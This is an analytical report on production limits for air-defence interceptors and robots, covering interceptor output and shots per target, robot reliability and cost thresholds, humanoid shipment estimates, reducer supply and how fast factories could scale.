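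Congress could also slow production. In August, 92 percent of the Patriot interceptors in the 2027 request still depended on a separate spending bill that might not pass. Funding delays also affect suppliers lower in the chain, where the sums are much smaller. In January 2026, Helicon was considering layoffs because budget disputes had delayed its binder plant's $15 million contract, which was worth less than four Patriot interceptors.

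ISS Tracker's *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck* reports that the Pentagon expects more than 2,100 air and missile defence interceptors of all kinds in 2027, roughly 70 percent more than before. Most of the expansion that the Iran war prompted will arrive later.

### Fewer shots per target

Better software could stretch the present stock while the factories expand. Air defence crews often fire two interceptors at one ballistic missile, because the first may miss and there may be no time for another attempt. A stock then covers:

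targets engaged = interceptors in stock ÷ interceptors fired per target

At two shots per target, 1,000 interceptors cover 500 missiles. If software cut the average to 1.5, they would cover 667, a third more. Without the software, the army would need another 333 interceptors to cover that many, which is more than six months of Lockheed's 2025 output for all its customers. Once the software had passed its tests, the army could install it on every compatible battery in far less time.

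Firing fewer interceptors at each missile is a real saving only if the same share of missiles gets through. If each shot succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, a crew that fires one interceptor at each missile instead of two lets five times as many missiles through.

As in a drone raid, crews can avoid this by holding back the second shot until they see the first one miss, but only when there is enough time. If f is the share of targets that leave enough time, and p is the success rate of each shot, then:

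average shots per target = 2 − f × p

If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, and crews can wait to see whether the first one hits before firing a second at five targets in eight, the average number fired per missile falls to 1.5. If they could wait every time, it would fall to 1.2, and 1,000 interceptors would cover 833 missiles with the same protection.

Software can gain some of this time by recognising a threat sooner, predicting its path more accurately and judging quickly whether the first shot hit. But a missile falling at two kilometres a second covers 60 kilometres in half a minute, so much depends on the range of the radar and the interceptor. Software also can't track a missile that its radar can't detect. CSIS warned in April that Iran might have damaged or destroyed several of the large radars that guide THAAD. The United States has received only 13 of these radars.

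Better choice of targets may save more interceptors than better timing. Software in Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets, already predicts where each rocket will land, and the crew lets those heading for empty ground fall. Software can also stop two batteries from firing at the same missile, or identify a cheap drone early enough for a gun to shoot it down instead.

FPRI reports that Ukrainian advisers in the Gulf were shocked to see coalition batteries fire eight interceptors at one Iranian drone. At about $4 million each, the interceptors cost $32 million, while the drone was worth $35,000. CSIS says American forces have almost never used Patriots on cheap drones, but that the Gulf states may have done so in the first days, so both accounts could be true. Neither gives a total for Patriots used this way. If a tenth of the 1,700 Patriots were fired at drones, better identification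 would have saved 170 of them, more than three months of output.

The evidence that software has saved Patriot interceptors in combat is weak. FPRI argues for better identification and firing rules that use fewer interceptors, but doesn't measure either. In July, Cancian and Park wrote in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that low stocks might force crews to take more risks with interceptions. Crews would then fire fewer interceptors per target, so a lower average in the next campaign wouldn't prove that the software had improved. An analyst would also need to know how many missiles got through.

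Even with perfect software, a crew has to fire at least one interceptor at every missile it wants to stop. An army that now fires two per missile can therefore at most double the number of missiles its stock can cover, while the production plan would more than triple yearly output. The two gains multiply, so raising output from 620 to 2,000 interceptors a year and cutting shots per missile from two to 1.5 would increase the number of missiles covered each year from 310 to 1,333.

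### Interceptors that are easier to build

Another way to avoid the delay is to design weapons that ordinary factories can make. Ukraine's interceptor drones are the most tested example. At their average success rate of 70 percent, Ukrainian crews needed about 5,000 interceptors to destroy the 3,500 drones counted by May 2026. Those 5,000 interceptors are eight times the number of Patriot missiles built in 2025. Even at $5,000 each, the top of their price range, all 5,000 together cost about as much as six Patriot missiles.

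The US Army has followed this example. It told Congress in April that it had bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones to use against Iranian Shaheds. The drones come from Perennial Autonomy, which also makes the Hornet. They cost less than $10,000 each, so the whole purchase cost less than 33 Patriot missiles. Coalition forces also used more than 450 Coyotes, a small interceptor from Raytheon, according to FPRI.

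Interceptor drones are quick to build largely because their task is easier. An interceptor drone with electric motors and a cheap camera can catch a slow, propeller-driven Shahed. It needs no rocket propellant or precision radar, and if it misses, the crew can often afford to send another.

An interceptor drone flying at 350 kilometres an hour is too slow to stop a ballistic missile. The PAC-3 MSE flies at least 15 times as fast and still has only seconds to make its final corrections. CSIS found no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD and the Standard missiles against ballistic missiles.

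Small rockets could help against targets such as jet-powered Shaheds, which are too fast for propeller-driven interceptor drones. The Estonian company Frankenburg Technologies is developing a very small guided missile for use against drones. Rockets need propellant, however, so large orders would add to demand for the chemicals that Patriot motors use.

Cheap interceptors can still conserve expensive ones, because once a Merops destroys a drone, no crew will fire a Patriot at it out of nervousness. This helps most when the enemy mixes drones and ballistic missiles in one raid, and it doesn't help when the enemy launches only ballistic missiles.

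The Pentagon also wants cheaper interceptors for harder targets. The Army is looking for one that costs less than $1 million and planned its first live firings for autumn 2026. The Missile Defense Agency wants one for ballistic and hypersonic missiles that costs less than $750,000. Lockheed has announced a version of the PAC-3 that it expects to sell for less than half the current price. None of these interceptors has been used in combat, and their price targets deserve some suspicion because nobody has yet produced them in quantity. The reported cost of LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed drone, rose from $35,000 in CSIS's April report to $55,000 in its August one.

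### Cheaper missiles for attack

Substitutes already exist for missiles that strike ground targets. A 1,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000 and does the same damage as a $2.6 million JASSM cruise missile, but an aircraft has to fly much closer to the target to drop it. American crews mostly switched to such bombs once they had destroyed enough of Iran's air defences. They could hardly count on doing the same over China.

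LUCAS avoids that risk with a range of about 500 miles, but its warhead weighs only 40 pounds. Matching the weight of one JASSM warhead takes 25 drones, which together cost about $1.4 million. That is cheaper than a JASSM, and the small warheads suit targets such as parked aircraft or fuel tanks. They won't break open a bunker that needs one large explosion, and the drones are slow enough for an alert defender to shoot down many of them. In the Iran war, the United States had too few LUCAS drones to match the size of Iran's salvos.

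If factories keep to the Pentagon's schedule, new low-cost cruise missiles will arrive in the thousands before most of the extra Tomahawks and Patriots do. The Pentagon signed an agreement with Anduril in May 2026 and expects the first 1,000 ground-launched Barracuda-500M missiles in 2027. Tomahawks take 34 months from contract to first delivery. The Pentagon's plans for low-cost missiles include about 10,000 ground-launched ones by the start of 2030 and requests for more than 27,000 air-launched ones over five years.

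Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues argue in *Out of Ammo* (2026) that only weapons of this kind can grow fast enough to help defend Taiwan within two years. Delivery times for established missiles support this argument. A Patriot that Congress pays for in the 2027 budget cannot arrive before May 2029. The argument is strongest for attacking ships and aircraft, where a defender can send many cheap weapons at one expensive target. Against ballistic missiles, the attacker has this cost advantage, and the cheapest interceptor now planned would still need a seeker and almost certainly a solid rocket motor.

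## Robots: work per machine and parts per machine

A Patriot interceptor destroys at most one missile, but a warehouse robot can pack boxes every day for years. For a fleet doing one kind of job:

tasks done per day = robots × hours worked per day × tasks attempted per hour × success rate

Suppose a company has 10,000 robots that each work 16 hours a day and attempt 30 tasks an hour. If their success rate, the share of attempts they complete properly, is 80 percent, together they complete 3.84 million tasks a day. An update that raises the pace to 45 attempts an hour and the success rate to 95 percent would increase that to 6.84 million. Without the update, the company would need about 7,800 more robots to match that.

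The next update has less room for improvement. Raising the success rate from 95 to 100 percent adds about 5 percent to output, and working 24 hours a day instead of 16 adds at most 50 percent. Speed has no fixed ceiling, but the motors limit how fast an arm can move, and a robot making coffee has to wait for the coffee machine. At 45 tasks an hour, with no breaks and no failures, the 10,000 robots would do 10.8 million tasks a day. A company that wanted 20 million tasks a day would need about 8,500 more robots.

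Developers often report only the success rate, measured on single attempts from a carefully prepared start. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper about a model that runs on the robot's own computer, argues that this isn't enough to judge a robot at work, and instead measures tasks completed per hour over long runs. A robot that attempts 10 tasks an hour and succeeds 99 percent of the time completes 9.9, while one that attempts 30 and succeeds 80 percent of the time completes 24. But the faster robot also fails six times an hour, and someone has to deal with each failure.

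### The reliability threshold

A failed task can cost more than the task was worth, because a worker may have to stop the robot, clear up and finish the job by hand. A robot saves labour only if:

share of tasks that fail × time to fix a failure < time to do the task by hand

If a task takes one minute by hand and a failure takes five minutes to fix, a robot must succeed more than 80 percent of the time to save staff time. At exactly 80 percent, staff spend as long fixing failures as they would have spent doing all the work themselves. On these assumptions, the 10,000 robots in the first example saved no staff time before the update, although they completed 3.84 million tasks a day.

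The next table applies the same assumptions to a $30,000 robot that attempts 45 tasks an hour for 16 hours a day, with wages of $30 an hour. It leaves out electricity, repairs and software fees.

| Success rate | Staff time saved per robot-hour | Robots one person can look after | Time to repay the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 2 minutes | 1.4 | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 23 minutes | 2.7 | 167 days |
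| 95% | 34 minutes | 5.3 | 111 days |
| 99% | 43 minutes | 27 | 88 days |

Few companies would buy the robot at 81 percent, but many would at 90. A model update could raise the figure that much within days, but the new buyers would then have to wait for factories to build their robots. If a million jobs became suitable for a robot and factories made 64,000 robots a year, filling those jobs would take more than 15 years.

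The success rate a robot needs depends on the job. A robot that drops a sock loses a few seconds, but if failing at a one-minute task jams a machine for 50 minutes, the robot would have to succeed more than 98 percent of the time to gain more time than it loses.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself much faster, in six weeks, if it worked around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour. The arithmetic is right, but the robot would have to be as fast as the worker and almost never need help.

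### Measured gains

A modern robot model takes in camera images and usually a written instruction, and produces movements. Most published measurements of these models come from the companies that make them.

In April 2026 Generalist, a robot-learning company, compared its GEN-1 model with the previous version on three jobs. The success rate rose from 50 to 99 percent for servicing robot vacuum cleaners, from 81 to 99 percent for folding boxes, and from 62 to 99 percent for packing phones. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of data from the robot for each job. It also folded a box in about 12 seconds, down from 34.

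Those two improvements would raise output from 86 good boxes an hour to 295. But Generalist timed only the folding. If fetching the cardboard and putting the box away took another 10 seconds with either model, output would rise from 66 to 161 an hour, a factor of 2.4.

Generalist says the older model wasn't good enough for commercial use and that GEN-1 is, for some tasks. This is consistent with a threshold for those tasks somewhere between the two models' average success rates, 64 and 99 percent. The company adds that some tasks it tried fell short of 99 percent, and that some would need an even higher rate.

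In *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence, another robot-learning company, describes how it made its model more reliable. According to the paper, getting a robot to succeed half the time is fairly easy. A robot that has only copied human demonstrations makes small mistakes, such as gripping a part slightly off-centre, which put it in positions the demonstrations didn't cover, where it is likely to make bigger mistakes.

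Physical Intelligence's method adds two kinds of practice. First, a person takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong and shows it how to recover. Then the robot repeats the task by itself while a second program estimates how close the robot is to finishing. The robot learns to favour movements that raise this estimate. The practice more than doubled the number of espresso drinks it made per hour. In longer trials, the robot made coffee from 5:30 am to 11:30 pm and assembled 59 boxes that a factory used for chocolates.

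Two customers of Physical Intelligence report results from working sites (Physical Intelligence, 2026). Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. After Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to its model's general training, Weave's staff stepped in half as often per load, and the robot had 42 percent fewer runs of missed grasps. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. If that is a share of time, the robot needed about 17 minutes of human help in eight hours, and one remote worker could in theory look after 27 robots. Both customers sell robots that use the model, so they aren't neutral, but they tested it on real orders and laundry.

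Robots do worse in places they haven't seen before. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes in 2026. The robots completed 56 percent of trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. A robot that fails 44 percent of the time saves labour only if fixing a failure takes less than 2.3 times as long as doing the job by hand, which may be true of a badly made bed but probably not of a broken lamp.

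General-purpose language models can now control robots too, by writing code for them. Playground, a company that ranks robot models, tracks five sets of tests in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent over the next three months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, leads the ranking.

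Running such a model is still expensive. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the top language model succeeds one time in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Playground projects that if the recent pace of improvement holds for a year, the model will succeed nine times in ten, and a task will take three minutes and cost $12. That is still $240 an hour, eight times the wage in Binder's example. Smaller models built specifically for robots should be much cheaper to run.

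One model can also serve many kinds of robot. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that runs the company's models in a data centre and controls customers' robots over the internet. Customers upload recordings of their robot doing a task, and the service adapts the model to it. One start-up, Almond, needed four days to get its two-armed robot to smooth the edges of parts used in the robot's own assembly. Physical Intelligence can improve the model without visiting the robots, but some early users had trouble with their network connections.

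### Precise work with simple grippers

Better software can also reduce the number of parts a robot needs. A gripper with two flat fingers is far simpler than a hand with many joints and touch sensors, and models have learned to do delicate work with it.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes four such jobs: driving a 3-millimetre screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. The screwdriver's tip has to line up with the screw to within a millimetre, but it is about 10 centimetres from the robot's grip, so a small error at the wrist becomes a larger one at the tip.

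The large model moves the tool into place. It also passes a compressed summary of the camera images to a much smaller program, which adjusts the large model's planned movements and learns from every attempt. Because this program is small, it can train on the robot, hundreds of times a second. For the Ethernet plug, 15 minutes of practice cut the median time from 228 control steps to 66. People operating the robot remotely took 146 steps.

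The faster insertion speeds up only part of the job. If the precise stage takes 20 seconds of a one-minute task, tripling its speed cuts the task to 47 seconds and raises output by 29 percent.

Benjie Holson, a roboticist, set 15 household challenges in September 2025 that he thought would require more than cameras and simple grippers. Within months Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, including spreading peanut butter and using a key. Holson told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he had expected both tasks to need force sensors, which the company's robots don't have. Instead, a camera on the wrist records how the rubber fingers and the object bend, and the model estimates the force from that.

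In Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robots completed the challenges 52 percent of the time on average. Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. A software update could not have made the gripper narrower, but a new gripper is a much smaller change than a humanlike hand.

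Holson thinks reliability and safety are now the main obstacles. A robot that can turn one sock inside out might fail with a different sock, table or lamp. Each step towards handling such changes seems to need about ten times as much data.

### Robots built in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each kind the world's factories made in 2025:

| Type | Made in 2025 |
|---|---|
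| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million |
| Drones | 16 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 |
| Humanoids | 16,000 |

Humanoid output has since risen very quickly, but estimates of the total differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports another count, by the market researcher IDC, and Tao and Zhang (2026) give the highest in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

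| Counted by | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers only) | Over 30,000 |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 (China only) | Over 40,000 |

The two highest counts come from Chinese industry bodies, which have an incentive to report large numbers. The researchers may also disagree about whether to count machines such as those with a humanlike upper body on wheels.

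Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). That is as many as Denain and Rivière estimate for all of 2025. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) puts Counterpoint's total for the first nine months at more than 38,000.

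Even so, these robots could do little of the world's work. Counterpoint's figure and Denain and Rivière's add up to about 54,000 humanoids made since the start of 2025. If each completed 684 tasks a day, like the updated robots in the first example, together they would do the work of about 77,000 people who each did one task a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour day.

Most humanoids do no such work. A photograph in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) shows one demonstrating a tea ceremony at a theme park, although the Committee of 100 says humanoids have moved into routine use. The robot's maker, AgiBot, is the largest producer of humanoids and had built 20,000 in total by September.

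Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). IDC gives China only 77.9 percent, but this is probably the share that went to buyers in China. Gasgoo's report that AgiBot had over 45 percent of the Chinese market fits this reading, because AgiBot's 8,600 robots are 45 percent of the 19,000 that IDC counts for China. The 97 and 77.9 percent figures can both be right if Chinese factories make almost all humanoids and export about a fifth of them.

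American makers have struggled to meet their production plans. Tesla promised 10,000 of its Optimus humanoids for 2025 and didn't deliver them. Denain and Rivière estimate that Agility's factory, RoboFab, makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, against a target of 10,000.

An American company with the best robot model would therefore have few American robots to run it on. Makers outside China have 3 percent of the machines, so each of their robots would need to do 32 times as much work as a Chinese one to match China's total. The American company could avoid this by running its model on Chinese robots, if neither government stopped it.

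Robotic arms may offer a faster route. Factories make about nine times as many arms a year as humanoids, even at the latest rate, and many more arms are already in use. Most older arms repeat movements that an engineer programmed. With cameras, which are easy to get, and a good AI model, some could handle parts that arrive in a different position each time.

### Reducers and other limiting parts

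A reducer, the gearbox in a robot's joint, trades the motor's speed for torque. With a ratio of 50 to 1, the joint turns at a fiftieth of the motor's speed and has 50 times its torque, minus losses to friction.

Humanoids use three main types of reducer. In a planetary reducer, small gears circle a central one inside a toothed ring. This design suits joints under heavy load, such as the thigh. A cycloidal reducer, common in elbows, has a lobed disc that wobbles inside a ring of pins. A strain wave reducer bends a thin toothed cup against a rigid ring, and is compact enough for wrists and fingers.

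Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each type by the number in a fairly simple humanoid:

3 million planetary reducers ÷ 6 per humanoid = 500,000 humanoids

2 million cycloidal reducers ÷ 4 per humanoid = 500,000 humanoids

So reducers cap production at about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times 2025 output, but only eight times the rate Counterpoint counted in the third quarter of 2026.

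The real limit is lower, because the calculation assumes that humanoid makers get every reducer in the world, and makers of robotic arms and other machines need them too. If humanoid makers got only a quarter of the supply, they could build 125,000 robots a year, about twice the latest rate.

Other parts would become limiting only at higher volumes:

| Part | Humanoids a year that world output could supply | Quadrupeds a year |
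|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | – |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | – |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

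An encoder measures the angle of a joint. A roller screw turns a motor's rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers around its central screw share the load, which makes it useful in legs. Denain and Rivière think their figures for these parts are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring aren't close to limiting production. A million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1 percent of the world's cameras.

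Complicated hands could change which part runs out first. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motor units that move a joint) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that widespread use of such hands could multiply the number of reducers per robot by three or more. Their simple humanoid has about 22 reducers, 12 of them strain wave. If the total tripled and all the extra reducers were strain wave, each robot would need 56 strain wave reducers, and the world's supply of 12 million a year would be enough for only about 214,000 humanoids. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the usual kind, so existing suppliers may not be able to make enough of them.

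Models that work well with simple grippers avoid this problem. In the example, a humanoid maker that used grippers instead of complicated hands could build more than twice as many robots from the same supply of reducers. Replacing legs with wheels would also save the reducers needed for hips, knees and ankles. Holson favours a wheeled base with arms and a head, mainly for safety, because a walking robot that loses power falls over.

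The risk with permanent magnets comes from China's near-monopoly on making them, not from the quantity humanoids need. If each humanoid's motors contained 3 kilograms of magnets, building 500,000 humanoids a year would take 1,500 tonnes, far less than electric cars already use. A Chinese export ban might force foreign humanoid makers to stop production, but it would hardly affect the Chinese companies that make 97 percent of humanoids.

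China is also well placed to expand the supply of reducers. Making them requires precision to within micrometres but no clean rooms, so they are much easier to make than computer chips. Japanese companies have long led the market, but Chinese suppliers now accept lower profits, invest heavily and work close to the robot factories, which lets them test a changed part quickly. These advantages can greatly lower prices, as they have for four-legged robots. Chinese makers, led by Unitree, have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent, and their cheapest models cost about $1,600.

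### The dispute over hardware

Binder writes that "hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation". He argues that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century, but they couldn't see or think. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. In each case, fairly crude hardware did skilled work because a person controlled it. A robot also doesn't need a hand to hold a drill if an engineer can bolt the drill to its arm.

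The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra takes a similar view in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published in Asterisk. She leans towards thinking that humanoids aren't useful yet because of their brains rather than their bodies, and leans the same way on self-driving cars.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that progress in robotics "isn't just an intelligence problem". An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, which its maker calls the most advanced in the world, can carry 4. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while two robot hands in the article have 17 and 94 sensors. Electric motors also perform badly when shrunk to the size of a finger joint.

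The article concludes that perfect software would let today's robots do some useful jobs but not everything people can do. Better hands would need new materials, and simulations are poor at predicting how an artificial skin will hold up after a month of hard use. AI could reduce the number of prototypes needed, but someone would still have to build and test the remaining ones.

These positions differ less than they seem to. Binder writes mainly about industrial work in factories that engineers can design around robots, while Inference Magazine considers every job people do. Binder also means that suitable designs exist, not that there are enough machines. He expects robots, and the machine tools that make them, to be scarce at first, which is consistent with the reducer calculation.

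They disagree about how much work needs strong, sensitive hands. One way to test this is to have a skilled person operate the robot by remote control. If the person can do the job, the robot's body is good enough and any remaining failure comes from the software. A failure by the person is harder to interpret, because remote control is clumsy. With the Ethernet plug, for example, the trained model took less than half as long as human operators did with the same robot.

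The results since late 2025 mostly favour Binder, since models have done several jobs without the force sensors that an experienced roboticist thought necessary. But in those jobs a camera could see the fingers. A mechanic who reaches behind a panel to loosen a bolt works by touch alone, and the published tests provide little evidence about such work.

Software progress may depend on the number of robots. Robots have to gather much of their experience by trying things, and their failures can break something, whereas language models learned from text that people had already written. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview on the website of the investor Sequoia Capital, two Physical Intelligence researchers argue that simulation alone can't prepare a model for the physical world. Weave's data from its own robots halved the need for human help. If this holds generally, the company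 with the most robots at work will collect the most experience and train the best models.

Generalist, by contrast, trained GEN-1's base model without robot data, using more than half a million hours of recordings from cheap devices that people wore while they worked. A company with few robots could do the same, although it would still have to make the devices and pay people to wear them.

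## How fast production could grow, with and without AI labour

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, buyers would want far more of them than existing factories could make. Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly industry run by people could increase robot production if money were no obstacle. Other researchers have asked how much faster production could grow if AI and robots also did the factory work.

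### Building a factory

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière treat it as one of the best guides to how fast a humanoid robot factory could be built, because assembling a humanoid is mechanically closer to assembling a car than to most other factory work. With unlimited money, they expect a new robot factory in China to take 6 to 9 months, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it would take two years or more.

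Refitting an existing American car plant is quicker, taking 6 to 10 months. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to switch its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles. Until new or refitted factories open, robot output can't rise much above its current trend. Small drones are an exception because they can be built in workshops, as Ukraine has shown.

A factory that has finished its first product may not have reached full production. Anduril's plant in Ohio finished its first YFQ-44A, a semi-autonomous military aircraft, on July 27, 2026, according to *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (Stassis, 2026). The plant's yearly output may not be clear for a long time.

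To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 110 million square feet of factory, as much as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the plants would take 40,000 construction workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. Their estimate for running the plants may be much too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people in its 70,000-square-foot RoboFab, and at that density the new plants would need nearly 800,000. Bigger plants should need fewer people per robot, and China could probably find 800,000 workers anyway.

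### Growth after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière also looked at how much faster factories expanded after past demand shocks. They compared yearly multipliers, where 2 means that output doubles every year. The last column divides the second multiplier by the first.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
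| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

By one estimate, a shock accelerates growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. This range excludes FPV drones, as well as synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing and took four years to become a large industry.

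The FPV multiplier of 1.32 seems low, because Ukraine alone made 2.75 times as many drones in 2024 as in 2023. It is close to the growth of all drone production, civilian and military, which has doubled about every 33 months. The figure probably includes camera drones, so it understates how much the war accelerated military drone production.

Denain and Rivière apply the range to robots by multiplying each type's current yearly growth by it. Output of four-legged robots has doubled every 10 months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. A demand shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, doubling output every five to seven months. Output of robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones would double every 10 to 16 months.

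Wartime growth may be a poor guide to how fast robot production could grow. A government at war can order a car factory to make tanks, which no robot company can do. Wartime output also fell sharply once the orders stopped. But a robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth more to buyers than anything in the table, so investors might spend more on removing each shortage.

### Robots and drones in 2030

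This scenario puts the shock at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière assume factories will by then be making about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 four-legged robots a year. The humanoid figure looks realistic. Counterpoint's count for the third quarter of 2026 implies an annual rate of about 64,000, so output would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000.

They then estimate yearly output at the end of 2030 in two ways, first by applying the accelerated growth for three years, and second by considering how fast companies could build factories and expand the supply of parts.

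| Machine | From growth rates | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The second method gives lower estimates for humanoids and four-legged robots because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of fast production. The supply of reducers would also limit humanoid production. Suppliers' current plans should quadruple reducer output by 2030, enough for up to 3 million humanoids a year. Making 5 to 15 million would take 10 to 30 times today's output.

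The second method is more convincing for humanoids, since we can't tell from a 1942 growth rate whether there will be enough reducers. For drones, the two methods roughly agree. The drone part most likely to run short is the propeller, which is much easier to make than a reducer.

### Wright's law

Machines usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described the pattern in 1936. Each time the total number ever built doubles, the cost of one more falls by roughly the same percentage. If that percentage is 20:

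cost after n doublings = first cost × 0.8ⁿ

After total production has doubled ten times, to 1,024 times its starting level, a machine costs about 11 percent of its original price. A $100,000 robot would cost about $11,000, and the same budget would buy nine times as many.

A factory's total output to date keeps doubling quickly only if its annual production grows. A factory that makes 1,000 missiles every year has made 2,000 after two years, 4,000 after four and 8,000 after eight, so each doubling, and the 20 percent saving that comes with it, takes twice as long as the one before. If the factory doubled its annual production every year, each would take about a year.

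The rate of saving varies widely between industries. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay by Davidson and Hadshar, collects estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve the cost. The last column converts them into the saving per doubling.

| Industry | Doublings to halve the cost | Saving per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
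| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its raw data. The figures for the whole economy and computer chips count doublings of research spending rather than of machines built, so neither directly measures how much a factory will save by making more of the same thing.

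### AI in factories today

AI can help people run factories better without replacing them, but American data suggest that the gains come slowly. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants. Only 22.8 percent reported any use of AI in 2021. The main obstacles were cost and the lack of a suitable use for AI.

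Productivity at first fell in plants that adopted AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured productivity as how much each plant produced from its labour, equipment and materials. A plant whose AI use was one standard deviation above average was 1.33 percent less productive than a similar plant with average use. For plants that were undecided about adopting AI, the estimated loss was about 44 percent. That estimate shouldn't be applied to digitally advanced plants, which were already well placed to use AI.

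The losses came partly from reorganising the work. Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants also dropped management routines that had worked well, which explains about half of their loss. Over the longer run, early adopters that survived grew faster. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021.

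These surveys predate today's AI models, so they are better evidence of how long factories take to adjust than of what AI can now do. More recent figures cover the whole economy. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but that this explains little of the national rise since late 2022.

Companies report larger benefits from particular projects. *数万家智能工厂背后，AI到底改变了什么？* (Shen, 2026) describes a steelworks in Nanjing that put more than a thousand sensors around its blast furnace and uses AI to interpret their readings. The share of its molten iron in the top quality grade rose by 10 percentage points, though this may not mean it made more iron. Siemens told Shen that its software should cut the time needed to build a ship by 30 percent. A shipyard limited by its number of docks could then build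 43 percent more ships, but the 30 percent figure is a forecast by the company that sells the software.

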